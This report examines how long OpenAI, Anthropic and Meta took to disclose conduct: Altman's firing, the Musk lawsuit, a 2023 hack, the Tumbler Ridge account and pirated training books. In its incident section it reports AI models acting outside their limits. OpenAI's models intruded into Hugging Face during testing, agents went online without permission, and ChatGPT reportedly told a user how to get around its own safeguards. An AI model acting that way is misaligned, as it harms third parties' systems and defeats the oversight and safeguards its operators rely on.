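The staff also had a great deal of money at stake. A tender offer was under way that month, and some employees feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of equity. During the crisis, Lightcap estimated in a text to Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that if Microsoft hired most of the employees, paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested equity. The smaller sum averages about $32 million each for 770 people, although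 the real distribution must have been very uneven. Employees with that much to lose may not have thought an unannounced product launch and a disputed conversation with a lawyer were worth risking the company over.

A longer announcement therefore probably would not have been enough. The directors' best chance was to have Murati explain the evidence to the staff before the letter began to circulate. She knew the evidence first-hand, and employees had more reason to trust her than directors they rarely saw. But this required her to agree that Altman had to go, and she did not.

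A proper account in March 2024 might have done more good, even though Altman was already back, because employees, investors and legislators spent the next two years deciding how far to trust OpenAI's leadership. The company completed its restructuring in October 2025, at about the time the first sworn testimony on the firing became public. State officials reviewing the restructuring could ask OpenAI for documents in private, but the charities and members of the public who objected to it had only the summary, the former directors' word and journalists' reporting.

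| Date | Reasons for the firing | Absence of a written report |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conduct | 17 November 2023: the board gives a one-line reason | 8 March 2024: OpenAI publishes a summary without mentioning that no report exists |
| First insiders' knowledge | Before the vote: Murati knows much of the evidence | By March 2024: Taylor and Summers |
| First public hint | 17 November 2023: "not consistently candid" | 8 March 2024: the summary leaves the loss of trust unexplained |
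| First public report | 26 to 28 May 2024: the former directors' article and Toner's interview | April 2026: The New Yorker |
| Confirmation | About November 2025: Sutskever's deposition becomes public | April 2026: Taylor defends the decision |
| Remedy | None: OpenAI has not published its own account | None |

The reasons for the firing had a disclosure lag of about six months and a confirmation lag of about two years. If the March 2024 leak counts as the first disclosure, the disclosure lag was less than four months. For the missing report, both lags were about two years and one month. Sutskever's testimony confirms what the directors had been told about Altman, but whether Altman meant to deceive them is still disputed.

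## OpenAI's private plans of 2017 to 2019 and the Musk lawsuit

The information about OpenAI that took longest to come out concerns its early years, when its leaders were working out how to pay for expensive research and who would control the organization. Most of what they discussed stayed private for six to eight years. Some of it came out in The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, and some in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which he lost because he filed it too late.

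### Brockman's diary

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that a nonprofit funded by donations could not afford the computing power they needed. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever spent about six weeks that August and September discussing a new structure, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The talks failed, largely because Musk wanted control. He then told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to the nonprofit.

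Brockman kept a journal on his computer. Late that year he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned it into a company three months later, "it was a lie". Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer later pressed him on an entry in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. He also wrote about how he might make a billion dollars. He testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

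The entries are good evidence that Brockman saw the problem with promising Musk something he might not deliver, but weaker evidence of a settled plan to deceive Musk. The founders announced their profit-making company about 16 months later, not three, and by then Musk had left the board. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers took the entries out of context and that Musk had backed a for-profit as long as he could run it. A trial exhibit supports part of this account, showing that in November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Musk wrote to Altman that it would probably be better to have an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit".

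The public first saw excerpts from the diary in January 2026. The failed talks had become public earlier, in March 2024, when OpenAI published emails about them days after Musk first sued. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI had told the public only that his departure would avoid a conflict with Tesla's work on AI. Musk knew this explanation was incomplete but said little about the talks for years, even though he was rich, famous and apparently under no threat of losing equity.

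### Governments, Microsoft and a disputed vote

The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's leaders had considered having governments compete to fund the company, and dropped the idea after staff objected. OpenAI says these were only informal discussions about how to encourage cooperation between countries. Having governments compete is hard to reconcile with the company's April 2018 charter, which warned against a competitive race that left too little time for safety.

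In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that several people had told him about a plan to start a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. His account was secondhand, but clear enough to count as a first public report. The New Yorker added detail and OpenAI's reply in 2026.

Altman also had a private understanding with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign as chief executive if both of them asked. All three acknowledge the understanding but differ on what it was. Brockman describes it as an informal offer that Altman volunteered. Even so, it was an odd arrangement for a company whose board was supposed to decide who ran it. It gave two employees a separate way to remove the chief executive, which directors might not have known about. Sutskever could not have used it in November 2023, because Brockman sided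 with Altman.

Microsoft's 2019 investment raised a more serious question about whether OpenAI could keep a promise in its charter. OpenAI had said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. In June 2019, according to The New Yorker, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, found a clause in the draft deal that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the clause was there until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

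Microsoft's veto over mergers would not have stopped OpenAI from helping a rival in other ways, such as sharing research or lending staff. But a merger is the most complete form of help, and a reader of the charter would not have guessed that an investor could forbid one. It is unclear whether the veto was still in force in November 2023 or was one of the obstacles that ended the merger talks with Anthropic.

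Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board, objected to the profit-making structure because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit. The New Yorker reported that notes from the time show him voting against it, while the official minutes record an abstention. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. Minutes are normally the better record, but the company writes them, and a "no" vote would have been more awkward for it than an abstention if a regulator had investigated the new structure. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and now Anthropic's president, so the dispute is also between people with ties to different AI companies.

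| Item | When it happened | OpenAI's public position | First public report | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks about a for-profit | August and September 2017 | It is a nonprofit | March 2024 | About 6.5 years |
| Brockman's diary entries | Late 2017 | It is a nonprofit | January 2026 | About 8 years |
| Governments competing to fund OpenAI | 2017 or 2018 | It wants to avoid a race | June 2024 | 5.5 to 7.5 years |
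| Altman's offer to resign | 2017 to 2019 | The board oversees the chief executive | April 2026 | About 7 to 9 years |
| Karnofsky's vote | By March 2019 | The new structure puts the mission first | April 2026 | At least 7 years |
| Microsoft's veto over mergers | June 2019 | It will assist a safer rival | April 2026 | 6 years 10 months |

The disclosures dated April 2026 may have come out earlier. Keach Hagey and Karen Hao both covered this period in their 2025 books, and if either book reported one of them first, that lag would be about a year shorter. The evidence also varies a lot in quality. Anyone can read Brockman's words in the court record, but readers must rely on The New Yorker's description of the Microsoft contract and the board minutes, which are not public.

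### How the lawsuit brought papers out

Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case and filed again in federal court on 5 August 2024, adding claims under RICO, an American law against racketeering, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

That December Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She refused because she considered it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. But she thought the public interest probably justified a faster trial on that claim. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she said the whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. In the end she took only three of Musk's dozens of claims to the early trial.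 Without the early trial, the public might have waited another year or two for much of the evidence.

Discovery in 2025 produced Brockman's journal and sworn interviews with the main people involved, including those behind Altman's firing. The court unsealed part of this material in January 2026. The same month, the judge rejected OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial, though she removed some of the claims against Microsoft, Law360 reported.

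OpenAI had argued from early on that Musk had sued too late, and that argument eventually defeated him. Gonzalez Rogers rejected it twice before the trial, because the two sides disagreed about what Musk had known and when, and she thought a jury should decide. If she had accepted it at the outset, there would probably have been no discovery to make the diary public.

A settlement could also have prevented much of this disclosure. According to The Ringer (2026), Musk approached Brockman about settling two days before the trial. After Brockman rebuffed him, Musk wrote that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. The Ringer suspected that one of Musk's aims all along was to force out embarrassing information about a competitor. If so, the public learned a good deal from a lawsuit that Musk brought for his own reasons and was ready to drop at the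 last moment.

The trial began on 27 April 2026 and included 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Lawyers posted exhibits online, often on the day the judge admitted them, so anyone could read the emails and text messages in full. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that although OpenAI had won, its worst governance documents were permanently in the public record.

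### What stayed out of the record

The depositions released in January were partial, some of the messages shown at trial had passages blacked out, and most of Brockman's journal is still private. When authors and newspapers suing OpenAI in New York over copyright demanded the journal, the company told the judge in February 2026 that handing it over would be a "severe invasion of privacy". That is a fair concern about a personal diary, but keeping the journal private makes it hard for outsiders to check OpenAI's complaint about missing context.

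The judge also kept out most of the evidence about AI safety. She stopped both sides from arguing about it at length and did not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). She would not let Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher testifying for Musk, use the word "extinction". She had a sound reason, since the case was about a charity's money, not whether AI is dangerous. But these limits may help explain why three weeks of testimony revealed so little about matters such as the Superalignment team's compute.

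Musk had dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial, so the jury did not decide whether anyone had defrauded him. The second phase, on what OpenAI might have to pay, lasted about an hour. The clerk interrupted to announce a verdict while Musk's expert was explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's $38 million in donations.

### Why Musk was too late

A limitation period is the time within which someone must sue. It can start later than the alleged wrong, when the plaintiff learns of the wrong or reasonably should have. According to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, the claim that Altman and Brockman had improperly profited at his expense. He filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024, so he was too late if the period had started before 5 August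 2021 for the trust claim or before 5 August 2022 for the other.

Musk put the date at late 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. That date would have made both claims timely, but OpenAI's lawyers pointed to a series of earlier warnings.

| Year | What Musk had seen | His answer at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Altman sent him papers on a plan to raise billions through a for-profit | He read only the first page |
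| 2019 | OpenAI announced its profit-making company, and Microsoft invested $1 billion | Investors' returns were capped, so OpenAI could still be true to its purpose |
| 2020 | Microsoft got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model, and Musk posted that this seemed "the opposite of open" | Altman reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit |

*Musk vs Altman*, an Al Jazeera explainer, covers the 2018 papers, and a PBS report by Bennett and Holmes includes Musk's answer about them. This is the least convincing of his three answers, because someone who had given $38 million had good reason to read past the first page of a plan to change the whole enterprise. His answer for 2019 is better, because a charity can own a business, and a limit on investors' returns is at least some evidence that the charity still comes first. If Altman did reassure him in 2020, Musk had some excuse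 for waiting, but by then he had already voiced his suspicions in public.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that both claims had been filed too late. Timing was the first question on the verdict form. Exlitem reported that the jurors ticked "YES" for each claim, after which the form's instructions were to skip the remaining questions. They did not have to explain which warning had persuaded them. The finding that Musk knew enough by 2021 is consistent with the three-year limit, but it does not establish how much he knew or whether he had been misled.

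Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected the advisory jury's finding but accepted it at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. The claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach also failed.

Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the verdict left the core claims undecided. The jurors never reached OpenAI's arguments that it had not promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk's donations came without conditions. They also never reached its defence that Musk had behaved badly by hiring away its staff for a rival. The verdict therefore supports neither Musk's statement that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" nor any claim by OpenAI that it kept its promises to its donors.

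Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Despite its headline, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (The Decoder, 2026) reports only that he intended to appeal. His lawyer Steven Molo expected to ask the court's permission to appeal without waiting for the claims left out of the early trial. No appeal ruling is known to have changed the outcome.

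An appeal would be difficult because higher courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and the judge suggested as much herself, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The advisory jury adds a complication. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the judge's own decision is the one that counts (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

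### Hidden from the public but known to a party

Musk took part in the 2017 talks, so they were never hidden from him. They stayed hidden from the public, including historians and job applicants, for more than six years, into 2024. By then the legal deadline for Musk's trust claim had passed, even though he had not yet seen Brockman's diary. A plaintiff who knows enough to sue usually can't wait for better proof, because the purpose of discovery is to obtain it.

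A company can therefore benefit from telling one person privately what it does not tell everyone else. Once that person knows, their limited time to sue begins, while other people still don't know there is anything to ask about. Most of those people could not have sued anyway, because American law largely leaves it to state attorneys general to police charities. Members of the public who read the diary in 2026 had no claim of their own.

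William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, defended time limits on lawsuits because evidence gets lost and people forget. He told the jury that witnesses had said they could not remember something between 150 and 200 times, nearly all of them on Musk's side. He had an interest in making this argument, but the problem is real and affects the other early cases too. Altman does not remember being confronted about the Microsoft clause, and people at the company disagree about how Karnofsky voted. A reporter in 2019 could have asked everyone in the room within weeks.

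## Security and safety incidents that OpenAI did not report publicly

In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology, and in 2025 a ChatGPT user wrote messages about gun violence that alarmed the company's staff. Both times, OpenAI discussed the matter internally and decided not to tell the police. The public learned of the theft more than a year later, and of the user's messages only after she had killed eight people.

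### The break-in of early 2023

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, according to two people familiar with the incident cited in The New York Times' *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024).

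The executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also decided not to tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The hacker seemed to be a private individual and, as far as they knew, no foreign state was involved, so they saw no threat to national security.

Keeping the break-in from the public is easier to defend than keeping it from the FBI. American data breach laws mostly protect personal information, and a private company that loses only its own secrets usually doesn't have to announce it. But a foreign government that wanted those secrets might well have used someone who looked like a private individual, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to find out whether one had. OpenAI could have asked the FBI to check without telling anyone else.

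The theft may not have done much damage. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told The New York Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else had it. She had an interest in saying so, but if she was right, what a hacker could learn from a discussion forum a year earlier was probably not dangerous either. Some OpenAI employees were more worried that if one person could get in, China might be able to steal something more important.

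### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

One of the worried employees was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI. After the break-in, he sent the directors a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he describes the company's security as "egregiously insufficient" to protect its algorithmic secrets, the ideas behind its models, and its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

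Aschenbrenner says human resources gave him a formal warning after he shared the memo with the board. He also says OpenAI's leaders were unhappy that he had shared it with the directors, who had apparently hassled them about security. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024 for leaking. By his account, reported by NDTV, the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, and OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation".

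The warning and the dismissal papers are not public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the document gave OpenAI formal grounds to dismiss him and the memo made its leaders less willing to forgive him. Either way, a formal warning to someone who had taken a security concern to the board would have discouraged colleagues from doing the same.

Probably several hundred people knew about the break-in after the April meeting, but no newspaper reported it for more than 14 months. That fits Beth Barnes's point about the force of ordinary confidentiality agreements. Aschenbrenner alluded to the break-in on a podcast in early June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and The New York Times published its article on 4 July. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had never reported the break-in publicly.

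OpenAI's quoted replies to The New York Times were about the memo and the company's security in general, and neither confirmed nor denied the break-in. The report is very probably right, since OpenAI could easily have denied a false story, but strictly speaking the confirmation lag has not ended.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to contact the police.

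At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only if their activity showed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

This is a serious argument, because very few people who write about violence commit any. If ChatGPT's systems flagged 10,000 people a year for violent messages and two of them went on to attack someone, reporting everyone would send the police after 9,998 people who would never have attacked anyone. Some of them would also stop confiding in a chatbot that might have calmed them down. But the argument is weaker for an account that a dozen employees had picked out for discussion, because they had already set aside most of the novelists and people letting off steam, and some of them still thought this user might be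 dangerous.

OpenAI probably didn't tell the police because its rule required a threat to be imminent. Lawsuits by victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). Both statements could be true if the threat seemed credible but not immediate. The attack came eight months later, so OpenAI may have correctly applied a rule that doesn't cover people who wait before attacking.

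The parties also dispute who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed on 2 September 2026 by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and said that the investigators report to Kwon. At least one complaint makes the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct knowledge. Kwon's quoted statement does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

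A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Because of that history, officers might have taken a report from OpenAI more seriously, or they might have concluded that it added little to what they knew.

### Ten days in February

According to the police, on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. About 25 people were injured.

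The next day, OpenAI met a representative of the British Columbia government to discuss a possible Canadian office, as arranged weeks earlier. On 12 February, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the RCMP, and officials put the company in touch with the police. The province gave this timeline in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) and said OpenAI had not told any member of government that it might have evidence about the shootings. Such evidence belongs with the police, and OpenAI's staff at the first meeting may not have known about the account. But someone at OpenAI presumably knew why the company needed a police contact when it asked for one.

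The public found out on 20 February, when The Wall Street Journal reported the internal debate, citing people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had banned the account and decided not to refer it to police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) followed that evening, Canadian time. The RCMP then confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them only after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

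The disclosure lag was therefore about eight months, but for most of that time OpenAI had good reason not to tell the public. It could hardly have published a named teenager's private messages just because they worried its staff. It makes more sense to say that OpenAI kept the information from the police for those eight months and from the public for the ten days after the attack. Without breaching anyone's privacy, OpenAI could have published the number of accounts its staff had debated and decided not to refer to the police. That number is still not public, so it is impossible to say how unusual the Tumbler Ridge case was.

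### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary sent the letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers questioned the company. OpenAI had begun to loosen its referral criteria several months earlier, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider the case a possible imminent risk. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

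If the criteria that would have caught the account were in place before February, OpenAI could have reviewed its recent bans and reported this one in time. The letter does not mention such a review. But O'Leary also credits "continued learnings", so OpenAI may have made the decisive change only after the attack.

The letter also revealed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police named her. OpenAI promised to improve that system, periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence, and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

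Outsiders would have trouble telling from OpenAI's public wording how much the rule had changed. In a blog post that April, the company still described its test as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", almost the same words as before. The difference is in how its staff interpret "imminent", which outsiders can't see.

In a March call with British Columbia's premier, David Eby, Sam Altman agreed to apologise and to help develop recommendations for mandatory reporting, according to CJDC-TV. Reuters reported in *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police* (2026) that Altman's letter of apology was dated 23 April. DW quoted Eby as calling the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The Government of British Columbia (2026) later said that OpenAI's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected. The province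 then sued the company in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

The messages themselves stayed private until September 2026, when an American journalist published some of them, including evidence that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its own safeguards. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the journalist was still waiting for answers from the company. Outsiders can't properly judge whether the threat looked imminent until they can read everything that OpenAI's staff read in June 2025.

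### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's next major incident became public within days because the victim announced it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published its *Security incident disclosure*. The company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

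Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing internally. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered the admission the same day. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity but does not say when, so it is unclear whether the company knew of its part when Hugging Face published. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's officials as "caught unaware".

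Four weeks after the admission, on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that another model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

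The missed warnings took longer to come out, and OpenAI gave a full account of them only two to three months later, in a technical report published on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report. A monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call had decided that the test could continue. About a month before that, an internal team had seen AI agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI staff had described some of this background at a security conference on 5 August.

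### Who else knew

| | 2023 break-in | Tumbler Ridge account | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the conduct | Early 2023: executives keep the break-in private | June 2025: leaders decide not to tell the police | July 2026: OpenAI's models break in |
| First insiders' knowledge | By April 2023: staff and board | June 2025: about a dozen employees | Late May and 27 June 2026: warning signs |
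| First public hint | Early June 2024: Aschenbrenner's podcast remarks | None known | 16 July 2026: Hugging Face reports an unknown intruder |
| First public report | 4 July 2024 | 20 February 2026 | 21 July 2026: OpenAI admits its part |
| Confirmation | None | 20 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Remedy | None known | By 26 February 2026: looser referral criteria | By 18 August 2026: stricter safeguards |
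| Disclosure lag | 14 to 18 months | About 8 months | Days |

The break-in and the Tumbler Ridge account differ from most of OpenAI's other cases because the company knew what had happened, considered whether to report it and had a reason not to. By contrast, OpenAI's leaders may not have known about the unreviewed release in India at the time. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company had set criteria for reporting. No written decision about the break-in has become public, but the executives asked similar questions about whose data the hacker had taken and who the hacker was.

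OpenAI also seems to have believed that it had no duty to tell the public, and legally it was probably right. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves rather than requiring them to report violent threats. Some American states have since set deadlines for reporting certain safety incidents. Without such a duty, each decision was up to employees who would have to deal with the consequences of disclosure.

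OpenAI had much less choice about disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face had its own security team and a log of more than 17,000 events, and had already gone to the authorities. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting its role within five days, but investigators might well have traced the intrusion to it anyway. The missed warnings are a better test of its openness, because only OpenAI knew about them. OpenAI published them much sooner than it had disclosed anything about the 2023 break-in, although by then state attorneys general were asking it to preserve its documents.

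In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing before release, according to Axios.

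## Pirated books in the training data of Anthropic and Meta

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta kept important conduct from the public for years. Between 2021 and 2024, each company downloaded millions of books from pirate websites to train its models. Authors sued both companies, and most of the details came out through court discovery. The public learned of Anthropic's largest download four years after it happened, and of Meta's first download from the same site after two years and three months.

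### Anthropic's permanent library

Anthropic began downloading pirated books within weeks of its founding in January 2021. The dates come from the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the main ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic, by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In January or February 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a "shadow library" that gives away books, including copyrighted ones. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another site, the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup wrote that Mann and the company knew these collections were pirated.

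Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, "for legal reasons", but it kept them and planned to "store everything forever", including books it had decided not to use for training.

Hundreds of engineers could copy books from this library, so a fair number may have known where the books came from, but none is known to have told the public. Ordinary confidentiality duties were probably enough to keep most of them quiet, even without Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements.

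### Why the models did not give the source away

A finished model contains no list of the files used to train it. Anthropic's engineers copied the books they wanted, removed page numbers and other clutter, and converted the text into sequences of numbers called tokens. The model then learned statistical relationships between the tokens. A bought copy and a pirated copy of the same novel produce almost identical tokens, so even if a model recited the whole novel, the text would not show where the company got it. Anthropic had both kinds of copy, because it later bought print editions of all the books at issue in the lawsuit, including six it had already pirated.

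The companies also made their models less likely to recite books. Anthropic put filters between Claude, its chatbot, and users. Meta gave its Llama models extra training against repeating copyrighted text. Meta's expert, using prompts designed to defeat that training, could not get more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests, but only from the Llama model most prone to reciting. These measures protected authors against users copying their books, but also removed a clue that the models had been trained on those books.

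The authors who sued Meta and Anthropic started from a published dataset called Books3. It had circulated openly, and most of its filenames identified the book inside, so writers could look for their own work. Meta's February 2023 paper on Llama 1 named Books3 as a source of training data. Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta on 7 July 2023, according to Daily Journal's *Judge allows Meta to amend copyright claim but has biting criticism*. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and their complaint also relied on Books3, which was part of a public collection called the Pile.

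Neither suit began with evidence of the much larger LibGen downloads. If Meta had published nothing about its data, the authors suing it would have had much less evidence. This gives companies a reason to publish less.

### The Anthropic ruling and settlement

American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Anthropic argued that all its copies were justified because it needed them for training.

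Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that the training was fair use, because the models used the books to produce something very different. He did not extend this ruling to Anthropic's library of pirated books. Anthropic could have bought the books, as it later did, and it had kept many that it never meant to train on. Its lawyer had conceded at the hearing that you can't "bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and take any textbook you want.

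Anthropic had also resisted saying which copies it used for training. It had given the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into various models, then took it back in April 2025. Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against the company. The Authors Guild called the seven million downloads a "stunning revelation", so even people who followed the subject closely seem not to have known how many there had been.

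Alsup's ruling rejected Anthropic's defence but was not a final judgment. He ordered a trial on the pirated library, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, as Harici reported. Another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. According to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the company will pay about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. The settlement covers far fewer than seven million books partly because the library held many duplicates, including five copies of one of Bartz's novels. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected complaints that the sum was too small, and calls the settlement the largest known in an American copyright case.

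### Project Panama

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. One proposal for vendors, quoted by Literary Hub, called for scanning 500,000 to two million books in six months.

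Anthropic called this Project Panama and wrote in an internal planning document, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The Washington Post published the line in January 2026, about a week after a court unsealed the document, according to *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026).

The Post reviewed more than 4,000 pages of filings and described the details as previously unreported, in a passage reproduced by beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*. The code name and the wish for secrecy do seem to have been new, but Alsup had already described the buying, cutting and scanning in June 2025, so the practice became public at least seven months earlier. *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) still called the documents "recently unsealed" in August 2026. Dating the disclosure from that article would overstate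 the lag by more than a year.

Alsup found the scanning lawful because Anthropic had paid for each book and replaced the paper copy with a single digital one. Anthropic deliberately kept the scanning project, Project Panama, secret, but the secrecy did not make it misconduct. The company may only have wanted to keep a useful idea from competitors.

### How Meta came to use LibGen

Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to test whether its books were useful for training, according to Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). If they were, Meta planned to license them or similar books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers often did not hold the necessary rights. Some ignored Meta, and only one named a price.

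In spring 2023, Meta decided to train on the LibGen books it already had, after staff took the question to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It checked that LibGen contained most of what certain publishers could offer, then gave up on licensing. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries.

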